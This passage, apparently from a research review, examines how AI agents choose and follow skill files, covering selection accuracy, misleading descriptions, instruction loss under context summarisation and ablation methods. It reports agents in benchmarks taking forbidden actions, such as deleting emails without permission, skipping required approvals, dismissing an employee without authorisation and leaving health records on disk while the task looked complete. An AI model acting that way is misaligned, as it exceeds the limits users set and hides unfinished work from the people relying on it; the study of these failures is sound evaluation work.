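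In the first experiment, the lists mixed skills from eight areas such as mathematics and translation. Both models chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Li describes this as a phase transition, in which accuracy stays stable up to a critical size and then drops sharply. The curve that Li fitted to the results is

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

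where N is the number of skills and α is the accuracy in a small store, about 0.97. The constant κ is the size at which accuracy falls to half of α, about 84 skills for GPT-4o and 92 for GPT-4o-mini. The exponent γ, which sets how steeply accuracy falls, was between 1.5 and 1.8. These values give an accuracy of roughly 70% with 50 skills, 43% with 100 and 20% with 200. That is a large decline but a fairly gradual one, so "phase transition" seems too strong.

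In the second experiment, both models always chose correctly from a list of 20 distinct skills. Li then used ten pairs of look-alikes, such as a skill that adds numbers and one that averages them, with requests that only one skill in each pair could satisfy. The list still had 20 skills, but accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. With ten groups of three look-alikes, GPT-4o chose correctly 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%. Some of the decline in the first experiment therefore probably came from similar skills that accumulated as the lists grew.

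Both of Li's models are old, but similar skills still cause errors in newer ones. In *SKILL++* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 received the names and descriptions of real skills and returned five for each programming request. Each request needed between three and five particular skills. With 87 skills in the store, Haiku returned every required skill for 92.5% of requests. That share fell to 36.4% when the store grew to 731 skills, mostly with ones that resembled the required skills. When the store grew to the same size with randomly chosen skills, the share fell only from 97.0% to 84.3%. The comparison suggests that similarity caused most of the larger drop, though the similar skills were a deliberate stress test, since another model had already rated them easy to confuse with the required ones.

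Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCoach*, compared three kinds of distractor at a fixed store size. Models could search the store and read the skill files before choosing, but did not carry out the task. Zhu and colleagues scored the choices with F1, which penalises both missing skills and unnecessary ones:

F1 = 2 × (correct skills chosen) / (skills chosen + skills needed)

An agent that needs only `expense-report` but also chooses `budget-summary` scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67. With 50 unrelated distractors, GPT-5.5 scored 0.84, Opus 4.7 0.87 and DeepSeek V4 Flash 0.70. With 50 very similar ones, the scores fell to 0.59, 0.71 and 0.46. Distractors from the same domain caused moderate confusion. The models could read the full files, so short descriptions cannot be the only reason for these errors.

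Store size still matters when stores are very large. With 50,000 distractors, Opus 4.7 chose none of the right skills for 40% of requests, and GPT-5.5 chose none for 60%. In Zhu and colleagues' test, F1 fell by at least 0.10 and stayed down from about 55 distractors for GPT-5.5 and 195 for Opus 4.7. These thresholds are probably less precise than they look, because several of the published rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests that the test used few requests.

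Studies of selection alone can also exaggerate how often agents load a wrong skill. Li's models had to name one skill, and Haiku had to return five, whether or not any fitted. An agent in an ordinary harness can continue without a skill, and in SKILL-USE, agents did so in nearly all the failures that larger stores added. When Zhu and colleagues allowed models to choose nothing, most usually did so if no skill applied, even if the store contained related ones. So in a real harness, a confusing list may cause agents to fail to load any skill more often than it causes them to load a wrong one.

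### Descriptions that mislead

A vague description can disrupt the agent's choice of skill without much effect on the final result. *SkillSeam* (Kang, 2026) started with a well-organised collection of 16 skills and damaged it one step at a time. One step replaced triggers that the model could check against the request with bland labels. Routing conflicts, in which skills compete for the same task, rose from 3 of 32 tasks to 30, and the agent loaded 2,061 tokens of skill text on average instead of 552. But accuracy fell by only 3.1 points, about one task in 32, so someone who graded only the results would hardly notice the problem.

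Earlier steps had already added a duplicate skill and made two others harder to tell apart. Bland labels might do less harm in a collection without these problems.

Kang also tested the effect of a duplicate by itself, using GLM-5.3-Flash and a store of two skills. One was the standard skill for recording expenses. The other was either an unrelated skill or a synonym for the standard one, with the same number of characters. Kang wrote 16 pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words, such as "record one personal expense" and "log one personal purchase". With the unrelated skill present, the agent always started with the standard skill. With the synonym present, it did not start with the standard skill in 15 of 32 runs, and rewording the request changed its first choice in half the pairs. It read both skills in 12 runs, which is a further problem if their instructions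 disagree.

A clear description can still be false. *SKILL++* includes an audit of 85 skills that Haiku had selected under their original descriptions, and 18 of them (21%) had descriptions that overstated what their instructions covered. For example, the description of one skill for drawing charts listed animation, which its instructions never mentioned. The 21% is a poor estimate for public skills in general, because the model is more likely to select a skill with an overstated description, so this sample probably contains more of them than a random sample would.

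Better wording can reduce these errors. The *SKILL++* method rewrites each new skill's name and description when the skill enters the store. A language model compares the new skill with the most similar existing one, describes what is distinctive about the new skill, and lists related tasks it does not cover. With 731 skills in the store, this raised the share of requests for which Haiku returned every required skill from 36.4% to 76.3%. In the Codex harness, the average gain as the store grew was 34.3 points with GPT-5.6 Luna and 11.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

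Names alone also made a difference. When the researchers gave more informative names to 81 skills whose names clashed, Haiku found every required skill for 11 more requests. Adding a meaningless suffix to make each name unique lowered the total by one. Evidently, a unique name helps only if it also describes the skill's purpose.

It is less clear whether a description should also say what the skill is *not* for. In *SKILL++*, adding such exclusions alone raised the score by 13.1 points. Kang added similar labels to a disorganised collection, and accuracy fell from 91.0% to 85.7%. Kang's explanation is that a label can state a boundary without making it easier to recognise when the skill applies. The *SKILL++* exclusions may have helped because they named the work of particular neighbouring skills. For the expense skill, "Does not cover budget summaries" would probably be more useful than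 "Not for general finance tasks".

A description is therefore hard to judge by itself. "Prepares a monthly expense report from a ledger" may work well until someone installs `budget-summary`, and then be too general. In *SKILL++*, Haiku initially found every required skill for 115 requests, but it failed on 62 of them once the store reached its full size, even though the skills they needed had not changed. So an author has to test a description again as the store grows. Anthropic's skill-creator plugin can help by generating requests that should and should not trigger the skill and measuring how often the agent gets them right.

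### Loading the instructions every time

A team can avoid the choice by putting its instructions in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session, such as CLAUDE.md in Claude Code. This removes the risk that the agent never invokes the skill, which happened in 56% of cases in a test that the web-hosting company Vercel ran in early 2026. In February 2026, however, Gloaguen and colleagues found that instruction files of this kind often lowered agents' success.

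The two findings are compatible because Vercel's figure shows how often a skill failed to reach the agent, while Gloaguen and colleagues examined whether instructions helped once they were there. The results from Liu and colleagues also suggest that the benefit of guaranteed loading varies. Telling agents to load every hand-written skill raised Qwen's pass rate by almost ten points and Claude's by about four, but did not help Kimi. Those skills also fitted their tasks closely, whereas much of a general instruction file is unrelated to the current request. Kimi and Qwen both did slightly worse with poorly matched skills than with none.

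An instruction file also takes up context even when the agent doesn't need it. Claude Code's `/doctor` command offers to move guidance out of CLAUDE.md and into skills, the opposite of what Vercel's result suggests. Even CLAUDE.md does not reach every agent, because Claude Code's built-in Explore and Plan helpers start without it.

Teams can also keep the procedure in a skill and put only the rule for loading it in the instruction file. Claude Code does something similar with its own commit instructions. If a team has a skill named `verify` or `simplify`, these instructions tell the model to run it before each commit, except for changes to documentation or tests. The model doesn't have to decide from the skill's description when to use it.

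CLAUDE.md could include an instruction to load `expense-report` before totaling any ledger. Explicit instructions worked well in OpenSkillEval, so the agent would probably be much more likely to load the $50 rule when handling the October request. This is practical for a few skills with important safeguards, but with instructions for fifty skills, the agent would again have to find the right one in a long list.

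## Which steps do agents skip, and does length make it worse?

Small chances of missing a step add up over a long procedure. If an agent carries out each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it carries out all n of them with probability

P(all steps done) = p^n

An agent that carries out each step 98% of the time completes a five-step skill like the expense skill in about 90% of runs, but a 30-step skill in only about 55%. To complete all 30 steps in 90% of runs, it would have to carry out each step about 99.65% of the time.

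In practice, omissions are not independent, because skipping one step can make an agent miss another. An agent that never opens the bank statement can't notice that the totals differ by more than $50. Some steps are also easier to miss than others. Suppose an agent always carries out 29 of the 30 steps but skips the last one, a deletion, in 60% of runs. Its average is still 98% per step, but only 40% of its runs are complete. If it instead did everything in 98% of runs and nothing in the other 2%, the average would again be 98%, and so would the share of complete runs. An average compliance score is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent finishes the whole procedure, and it doesn't show whether an author could prevent most failures by fixing a single step.

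### Instructions that depend on each other

Agents often fail when one instruction limits or completes another. *SLBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these dependencies into eight relations and tests six models on them. The last column gives the lowest and highest failure rates among the models.

| Relation | Meaning | Example of a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Something must be true before an action is allowed | Sending an email before approval | 38–86% |
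| Postcondition | An action is incomplete without a follow-up | Processing health records but leaving the files on disk | 36–57% |
| Constraint | An action is allowed only within a limit | Using raw database queries where the skill rules them out | 9–80% |
| Conjunction | Several obligations all apply | Preparing an update for one of two databases | 0–50% |
| Fallback | A second procedure applies if the first fails | Continuing a failed deployment instead of reversing it | 0–18% |
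| Exception | A special condition suspends the default | Using the emergency route for a routine fix | 33–57% |
| Override | The stronger of two instructions wins | Following a permission despite a critical blocker | 25–100% |
| Conflict | Two instructions cannot both be satisfied | Changing files during a read-only review | 50–67% |

The expense skill contains at least two of these relations. Comparing the totals is a precondition for filling in the template, and deleting the temporary copy is a postcondition of running the script.

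Chen and colleagues sampled 5,224 skills from SkillsMP, a public collection, and used GPT-5.4 to extract the relations. They found that 3,622 of the skills, or about 70%, contained at least one. The analysis produced usable results for only 3,751 skills, and 97% of those contained at least one. Neither figure is a good estimate for public skills in general, because the sample came partly from searches for words such as "approval" and "rollback".

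From this sample they built 86 test cases, favouring relations where a mistake would do real harm and leave evidence in files or commands. Each case gives the agent the original skill, a folder of files and a plausible request, sometimes with mild pressure to get everything done. The cases are deliberately difficult, so failure rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

| Model and harness | Safe | Unsafe | Inconclusive |
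|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 29.8% | 70.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Codex | 33.7% | 57.0% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | 32.6% | 39.5% | 27.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 36.0% | 53.5% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 44.2% | 43.0% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 29.8% | 35.1% | 35.1% |

The differences between models are hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues apparently scored GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on a different number of cases than the other models, since no whole number of cases out of 86 gives 70.2% or 35.1%. Opus 4.7 had the lowest unsafe rate but also the most inconclusive runs. Of its runs with a clear verdict, 54% were unsafe, compared with 49% for Sonnet 4.6.

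Five of the six models failed more than half of the precondition cases, usually by acting before a required check or approval. All six did fairly well on fallbacks, perhaps because an agent tends to stop when its first attempt fails. The high rates for overrides and conflicts are less certain because, judging by the percentages, there were only about four override cases and six conflict cases.

### A finished task with files left behind

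In one test, a skill for handling uploaded clinical notes required the agent to delete the notes and session files after processing, to remove protected health information from the logs, and to do both even when an error occurred. The agent updated the upload process but left `note.txt` and `summary.json` on the disk.

The agent did the visible part of the job, so a person who read its reply or tried the new upload process could easily have accepted the work. Only someone who looked at the disk would have found the privacy leak. An agent makes the same mistake if it hands over a correct expense report but doesn't delete its temporary copy of the ledger.

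The *SLBench* grader looks at files and commands for this reason. It first searches for evidence of a violation, such as a forbidden command or a missing field in an output file, and marks the run unsafe if it finds any. Otherwise it searches for evidence that the agent respected the relation, and marks the run inconclusive if it finds too little.

This order strongly affects the results. Chen and colleagues reran 16 cases with Sonnet 4.6 and checked each run for both kinds of evidence. Six runs (37.5%) contained both, and the grader marked only those six unsafe. The unsafe rate would have been 18.8% if evidence of compliance had taken priority, and zero if mixed evidence had counted as inconclusive.

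Chen and colleagues put violations ahead of signs of compliance because the violations were actions, while the signs of compliance were mostly words or the existence of a file. In one run, the agent wrote a suitable changelog but also committed the change, although the skill's instructions were to leave that to another tool. This order makes sense for safety rules, because mentioning a rule does not make up for breaking it. But the resulting rate includes every run with at least one detected violation, so it will look worse than an average compliance score for the same behaviour.

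### Making the rules easier to notice

*SLBench* also includes a remedy called SLGuard. The agent first turns the skill into a short checklist of what it must do beforehand, what limits apply and what must happen afterward. The prompt tells the agent to obey the checklist even if the user's request encourages shortcuts, and to check it again before reporting that the work is finished. Chen and colleagues tested SLGuard on 11 cases in which GPT-5.5 had violated the skill in Codex. With the checklist, it did so in four, which they report as a 63% reduction. Two of the three cases involving preconditions still failed.

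In another experiment, three people read the skill for each of 12 cases that an agent had failed, and a majority agreed on the safe action in every case. The researchers then rewrote the skills to make conditions and follow-up steps more prominent, without changing the policy. Violations fell from 11 of the 12 cases to five. In one of those five, the agent still declared a handoff complete before the reviewer had approved it.

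These results suggest that agents miss some rules because the rules don't stand out, even though a careful person can find them. But the researchers selected cases that the agent had already failed, and agents behave differently from run to run, so some of the failures might have disappeared on a second attempt anyway. Repeating the original runs several times would show how many. SLGuard also tells the agent to put the skill ahead of pressure from the user, so part of its benefit may come from changing the agent's priorities rather than helping it notice more rules.

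### Prohibitions in a long conversation

The *SLBench* runs were short. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) studied longer ones, in which 12 models investigated a scripted server fault. On the second turn, the model read a policy file, much as an agent opens a skill. Of the file's eight formatting rules, three required the model to include something in every response, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the model had to write a detailed incident report, and text searches checked whether it followed the rules.

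The table shows how often Mistral Large 3 did so, with 30 trials at each length.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 93% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 97% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
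| No "however" | 100% | 90% | 97% | 97% | 93% | 100% |
| Required items (lowest of three) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 93% | 97% | 100% |

Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less as a conversation gets longer but keep following requirements. The table supports a narrower claim, because adherence fell sharply for only two of the five prohibitions. The pattern also varies between models. Qwen 3.5 followed the rule against bullet points in 60% of trials at turn 5 and 10% at turn 25, but it also left out a required closing tag more than half the time at every length. Gemma 4 31B hardly broke any rule. Gamage recorded adherence to individual rules for only four of the 12 models.

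In SKILL-USE, by contrast, every model followed prohibitions better than required steps. The results probably differ because compliance depends more on what the agent would have done anyway than on whether a rule says "do" or "don't". The rule against bullet points forbids something models readily do in a long report, whereas many of the prohibitions in SKILL-USE covered actions that agents had little reason to take. Even agents that never opened the skill respected about 60% of the prohibitions.

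The required actions also differed. Gamage's were short, fixed phrases that the model repeated in each response, so it could copy them from its earlier responses. The required steps in SKILL-USE were real work, and doing one step doesn't remind an agent to do the next. Following a rule against bullet points also leaves the model no example to copy, and breaking it even once leaves a bad example. By this reasoning, "Do not fill in the template before the user answers" is a vulnerable rule, since the user asked the agent to fill in the template.

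Gamage attributes the decline to diluted attention, in which the policy has less influence on the next response as the conversation adds more text. The experiment did not measure attention, and one of its comparisons suggests that length only partly explains the decline. Adding about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools made Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B break more rules. Neutral text of similar length produced 38% of that effect in Gemini and none of it in Llama. Text that resembles the agent's work may therefore distract the agent more than the same amount of other text.

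### Long policy documents

Earlier tests of procedure-following used short policies. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), later renamed SOPBench, gave each rule to the agent in plain text and to the grader as code. (SOP-Bench, with a hyphen, is a different benchmark.) Its 663 tasks covered banking, healthcare and three other kinds of service. To pass, an agent had to break no rule, leave the database in the correct state and make all the required checks in the right order. The last condition kept agents from passing by guessing that a customer was eligible. GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks, and six other models passed between 31% and 49%. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, passed 92% of the healthcare tasks, the only ones it attempted.

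In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on much longer documents. Their 65 tasks take place in fictional companies whose handbooks run from 20 to 124 pages. A typical task is to deal with the day's emails according to the handbook. Each task changes details such as spending limits and approvers' names, so a model cannot rely on a version it has seen before. Programs then check an average of 12.7 criteria per task, including whether the agent did anything forbidden.

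Claude Fable 5 met every criterion in 36.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 23.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 21.9%, all at their highest reasoning settings. More reasoning did not reliably raise scores. Opus 4.8 gained 3.0 points, GPT-5.5 stayed the same and GLM 5.2 lost 2.7 points.

In these results, an agent's misses also tended to occur in the same runs. GPT-5.5 met all the criteria in 21.5% of runs. If its misses were independent and equally likely, it would miss each criterion about 11% of the time, and about 57% of its runs would have at most one miss. The actual figure was about 32%. For Opus 4.8 it was about 46%, also below the 57% that independence predicts. Misses can cluster because some tasks are harder than others and because a single wrong action can violate several criteria.

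Gemini 3.5 Flash took one such action. A pharmacy's handbook required laboratory results from the past six months and prohibited submitting a request to the insurer if they were older. The results in the file were one day too old, but the agent submitted the request without opening them. It broke every prohibition the grader checked.

Agents can also carry out a check but misread the result. Another handbook required a manager's approval for certain items over $5,000. Opus 4.8 found the approval message for a $7,500 item and looked up who had posted it. The poster was the junior analyst who had incurred the expense, but the model mistook this person for the finance controller and cleared the item.

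Panavas and colleagues conclude that a handbook's influence fades as the agent makes more tool calls and reads competing messages. That fits broader research on context length. According to *Slipstream* (2026), models become less accurate as their context grows, even when all the relevant information is still there, with reported drops between 13.9% and 85%. But *HANDBOOK.md* has no short version of each handbook for comparison, so it cannot show how many of the failures come from length. The runs averaged about 30 tool calls, and none grew long enough for the harness to summarise the conversation.

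### When the harness summarises the conversation

In a longer session, the agent may lose instructions when the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Claude Code then restores only the start of a long skill, so Anthropic advises skill authors to put the most important instructions near the top. That advice is hard to apply to cleanup steps, which naturally come last.

An agent can also lose the descriptions of skills it has not yet used. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* (May 2026 version) explains that Claude Code does not reload the list of skill descriptions after summarising the conversation. If a user first asks for an expense report late in a long session, the model may no longer have the description it needs to find the skill. Claude Code does reload CLAUDE.md. The unofficial guide claudefa.st notes that whether text survives depends on how the harness loaded it,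 not on how important it is.

Many other harnesses use a simpler method. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex sends the whole conversation to the model with a fixed prompt asking for a summary, and most popular agents do much the same. Codex also warns users that repeated summaries can make the model less accurate. If a harness relies on the summary alone, the model loses any rule the summary leaves out.

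When agents summarise their earlier work, the summaries often leave out rules they were given. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two, even though the models were instructed to keep constraints when summarising. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51. These differences between models may explain some of the increase in missing rules, because the GPT models summarised more often and so probably produced most of the later summaries.

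Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real Claude Code sessions. The summaries lost 6% of users' requirements for what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. Skills consist largely of the last two kinds of instruction. But because Claude Code puts the skill text back after summarizing, a rule in a skill may last longer than the same rule typed by the user.

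Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do after such a loss in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until told. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails without permission before the harness summarised the conversation, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the rule (37%), and in two of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%).

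When the user restated the rule after the summary, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so the lost text was an important cause, but restoring it didn't solve the whole problem. In one session, the summary had also redescribed the job as deleting promotional emails and spam, which would leave the agent with a misleading account of the task even after the user restated the rule. Wang and colleagues had more success with a separate program that collects the user's constraints and appends them to each summary. It preserved more than 90% of the constraints in three kinds of long conversation, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary summaries.

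### Why agents leave steps out

Lost text has the best experimental support of the proposed explanations, because violations fell when Wang and colleagues restored the missing rule. But it only applies when a session is long enough for the harness to summarise, so it cannot explain the failures in *HANDBOOK.md*, where the full conversation stayed in context. Length also cannot explain most of the failures in *SLBench*, where the skill and other files typically came to only 3,000 to 5,000 tokens. Agents skip steps in short tasks too, and longer tasks give them more ways to fail.

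Longer sessions could plausibly dilute a model's attention to its instructions. Gamage's experiment shows that extra text can make a model break more rules, but the text's content matters as well as its length. The experiment does not separate the effect of weaker attention to the policy from that of the model copying its own earlier responses. A test could replace those responses with ones that follow every rule and see whether adherence still declines.

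For short tasks, a better explanation for skipped steps is that the rules don't stand out. Chen and colleagues tested this directly by rewriting skills and adding checklists. Both changes helped, but the test covered very few cases.

An agent may also stop once the visible task looks finished. This fits the clinical files and would explain why cleanup steps are at risk, but none of these studies tested it by moving a cleanup step earlier in the procedure. It also can't explain missed preconditions, which come before the visible result and caused at least as many failures in most of the models.

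Finally, an agent may notice a step and decide that it is unnecessary. In one *HANDBOOK.md* run, GPT-5.5 searched for the written authorisation it needed before dismissing an employee, found none and went ahead. It had evidently noticed the rule, but the trace doesn't show why it disregarded it. A direct test would change only the reason for a step. In the expense skill, for example, the temporary copy could contain either public figures or employees' bank details. If agents deleted the copy much more reliably when it contained bank details, that would suggest they were judging whether the step mattered. If they left both versions behind equally often, an oversight would be more likely.

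## How can one test whether the skill text caused the result?

A correct expense report doesn't show that the skill's text produced it, since a capable model might have produced the same report without the text. The agent may also have been lucky, in which case a second run would fail. The bundled script may have produced the report, with the text contributing little more than the script's location. Or the text may have made the model more careful in general, as a page of instructions about something else would have.

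To find the cause, a tester changes one thing, keeps everything else the same and sees whether the result changes. When the tester removes something, researchers call the test an ablation.

### From one pair of runs to a controlled test

The simplest test is a paired run, in which the same model attempts the same task once with the skill and once without it. The difference in results reflects everything that came with the skill, including its scripts, the extra text and any tool for loading it.

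One pair is not enough, because results vary from run to run. Suppose the agent produces a correct expense report in 8 of 10 runs with the skill and 6 of 10 without it. The difference is 20 percentage points, but its standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 10 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 10) = 0.20

or 20 points as well. With 400 runs of each kind, the standard error would fall to about 3 points.

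Some published gains are small enough to be due to chance. *SkillJuror* (2026) tested whether splitting skills into files that the agent opens as needed improves results. The new layout produced 17 more passes in 410 matched trials, a gain of 4.1 percentage points with a margin of error of 6.0. The data are therefore also compatible with a loss of almost 2 points, though the paper calls the gain "positive but modest".

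If repeated runs do show a difference, further comparisons can narrow down its cause. Each one replaces the normal skill with something else.

| What the agent gets instead | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|
| No skill and no way to load one | The total effect of offering the skill |
| A tool for loading skills that returns nothing | The effect of the text, apart from the tool |
| A placebo skill of the same length and layout, with no useful content | The effect of useful content, apart from extra text |
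| A real skill for an unrelated job | The effect of instructions that fit the task, apart from having instructions at all |
| A corrupted copy of the skill, with wrong instructions | The effect of the instructions being correct |
| The skill with one part removed | The effect of that part |

For the expense skill, a corrupted copy might tell the agent to count refunds as spending. An agent that relies on the text should then produce wrong totals. If its totals are as accurate as before, it is probably ignoring that instruction.

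A placebo can change the result if it covers the same activity as the skill. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) tested a published skill for Associated Press style against a placebo with general advice on news writing and none of the specific rules. One model, Nemotron, used the form required by the skill's rule about the word "over" in 15 of 43 briefs with the placebo and in only one without it. The paper concludes that a control that cannot help has to come from an unrelated activity. A placebo about the same activity tests whether the skill's specific rules add anything to general advice.

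All these comparisons usually measure success, so they can miss a skill that changes how an agent works but not whether it succeeds.

### SkillsBench: the same tasks with and without skills

The largest set of paired runs comes from SkillsBench (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The current version has 87 tasks in eight domains. The researchers ran each task three times with its hand-written skills and three times without them, using 18 combinations of model and harness. The task instructions never mention the skills, and a program checks the result. To keep skills from giving away answers, the researchers rejected any that contained a task's file names, special numbers or expected output.

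Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. The gain was 16.2 points in the benchmark's first version, which covered seven combinations with older models in February 2026. The table shows some of the current results.

| Model and harness | Without skills | With skills | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 |
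| Claude Opus 4.7, OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OpenHands | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |

In Vals AI's November 2026 rerun, ten models scored higher with skills, with gains ranging from 17.6 points for Grok 4.6 to 25.4 for MiniMax-M3. Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 21.0 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 21.2 in the OpenHands harness but 13.6 in the original study, so the size of a gain depends partly on chance or on details of the set-up. Vals AI ranks models by their score with skills, such as Claude Fable 5.1's 61.6%, which doesn't by itself show how much the skills helped.

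Studies differ in how they score runs that time out. Li, Liu and colleagues count a timeout as a failure if they have no completed run to replace it. BenchFlow's *SkillsBench v1.1*, the official release, leaves timeouts out of its scores. If a skill's long procedure makes an agent run out of time, leaving out those runs hides the harm.

The average gain is probably higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers built the benchmark by rejecting tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a plan for a new benchmark, makes the related criticism that most evidence comes from tests in which someone has picked the right skill for the task, whereas in practice agents choose from whatever is installed. The new benchmark will therefore compare results with no skill, with a hand-picked skill and with the agent's own choice from a library.

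SkillsBench also has no placebo, and it acknowledges that part of the gain could come from having more text in context. It did test skills that the agent had written for itself, which lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points. This suggests that extra text is not enough to produce the gain, but the control is weak because agents never looked at those skills in most of the audited Codex and Gemini CLI runs. Many of the hand-written skills also include working scripts, so the gain reflects the effect of the whole folder, not just the text.

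Chance can cause small differences in the pass rate on a single task. Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, which Li, Liu and colleagues explain partly by skills that prescribe an unnecessarily heavy method. But each task had only 54 runs with skills and 54 without, so even the largest drop, 7.4 points, amounts to four runs and could easily be due to chance. Chance could not account for the largest gains, such as on a task about replaying a model's cache, where agents passed 1 of 54 runs without the skill and 51 of 54 with it.

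### Why the comparison has to use the same tasks

The SkillsBench average includes runs in which the agent never opened the skill, so it doesn't measure what happens when an agent does retrieve one. *Skill Following* (Cho and Park, 2026) shows why it is misleading to measure this by comparing an agent's success on tasks where it retrieved a skill with its success on the others.

They tested 17 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on short Python exercises and on Math500, a set of mathematics problems. The models could search a library of nine coding skills or eight mathematics skills, and each search put the full text of the three best matches in context. Every model also attempted every problem without the search tool. For the n problems on which the model retrieved a skill, the paired effect is

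paired effect = (b − c) / n

where b is the number of problems the model failed without the tool and solved with it, and c is the number it solved without the tool and failed with it. Problems with the same result both times contribute nothing.

Suppose an agent handles 100 expense requests and loads the expense skill for 40 of them, mostly ones with tidy ledgers. It gets 32 of those 40 right, or 80%. On the other 60 requests, which have messier ledgers, it gets 30 right, or 50%. This 30-point difference doesn't isolate the skill's effect, because the agent loaded the skill for easier requests. The tester then repeats the 40 requests with the skill removed, and the agent gets 36 right. The skill turned two failures into successes (b = 2) and six successes into failures (c = 6), so the paired effect is (2 − 6) / 40, or −10 points.

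Eight changed results are too few to be sure that the skill did harm. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 29% of the time. Cho and Park use this calculation, known as McNemar's exact test, to check some of their results.

In their most striking example, Llama-3.3-70B did 14.2 points better on Math500 problems where it retrieved a skill than on those where it did not. But on the 99 problems where it retrieved one, b was 3 and c was 42, so the paired effect was (3 − 42) / 99, or −39.4 points.

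The published figures imply that roughly 10 points of the misleading 14.2-point gain came from easier problems. Without the search tool, Llama would have scored about 10 points higher on the 99 problems where it retrieved something than on the 141 where it retrieved nothing. The rest of the gain came from a slightly smaller drop in score on the 99 when the tool was offered. The drop was 42.1 points over all 240 problems, and must have been about 44 points on the 141.

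The skill text cannot explain most of these losses, because Llama lost just as much when it had no skill text to read. The smaller model Qwen2.5-7B lost 65.8 points on Math500 when the tool was available, even though it never retrieved a skill. Merely offering the tool must have disrupted its answers, perhaps because the model wrote a search request instead of an answer.

In the coding tests, the two methods gave effects of opposite sign for 17 of 52 combinations of model and problem set. The error could also make skills look harmful when they helped. On one set of coding problems, Qwen3-235B scored 7.0 points lower where it retrieved skills than where it didn't, but the paired effect was a gain of 15.5 points.

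### Changing what the search returns

Cho and Park then varied the retrieved text for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite, two models that had done worse with skills on the coding problems. The search returned the normal skills, unrelated skills, filler with no information, deliberately misleading text, or nothing. The table gives the paired effects in percentage points.

| Text returned | DeepSeek, where it retrieved text | DeepSeek, all problems | Gemini, where it retrieved text | Gemini, all problems |
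|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal skills | −15.9 | −15.8 | −17.9 | −17.9 |
| Random skills | −15.1 | −15.4 | −15.4 | −17.9 |
| Filler | −10.2 | −10.8 | −5.0 | −7.1 |
| Corrupted text | −9.1 | −9.6 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Nothing | – | −10.0 | – | −15.4 |

Misleading text harmed DeepSeek no more than the normal skills did, and random skills did about as much harm as the right ones, which suggests that DeepSeek wasn't relying on what the skills told it. When the search returned nothing, DeepSeek still lost 10.0 points, nearly two thirds of its loss with normal skills, and Gemini lost 15.4 points, most of its loss of 17.9. The tool itself and the instructions for using it therefore seem to have caused most of the harm.

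These results do not show that normal skills are worse than corrupted ones. DeepSeek's 6.8-point gap is small enough to be chance, and the conditions did not use the same problems. The normal skills ran on three different sets of 80 problems, while the other conditions ran three times on a single set. When Cho and Park compared normal skills with filler on shared problems, DeepSeek did between 0 and 4.1 points better with normal skills, reversing the order in the table. Gemini did worse with normal skills in all three comparisons, but only one difference was clearly larger than chance.

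The answers also suggest that the models made little use of the skill text. GPT-5.5 examined the 45 cases in which DeepSeek had solved a problem without the tool but failed after retrieving a skill. In 29 of them, it found no clear sign that DeepSeek had used the skill in its answer. Another seven were formatting failures, such as traces of the tool left in the answer. Human reviewers checked a sample of such cases from both models and agreed with GPT-5.5 84% of the time on whether the skill had been used at all. But text can influence an answer without leaving a visible sign, so these labels are weaker evidence than the controlled comparisons.

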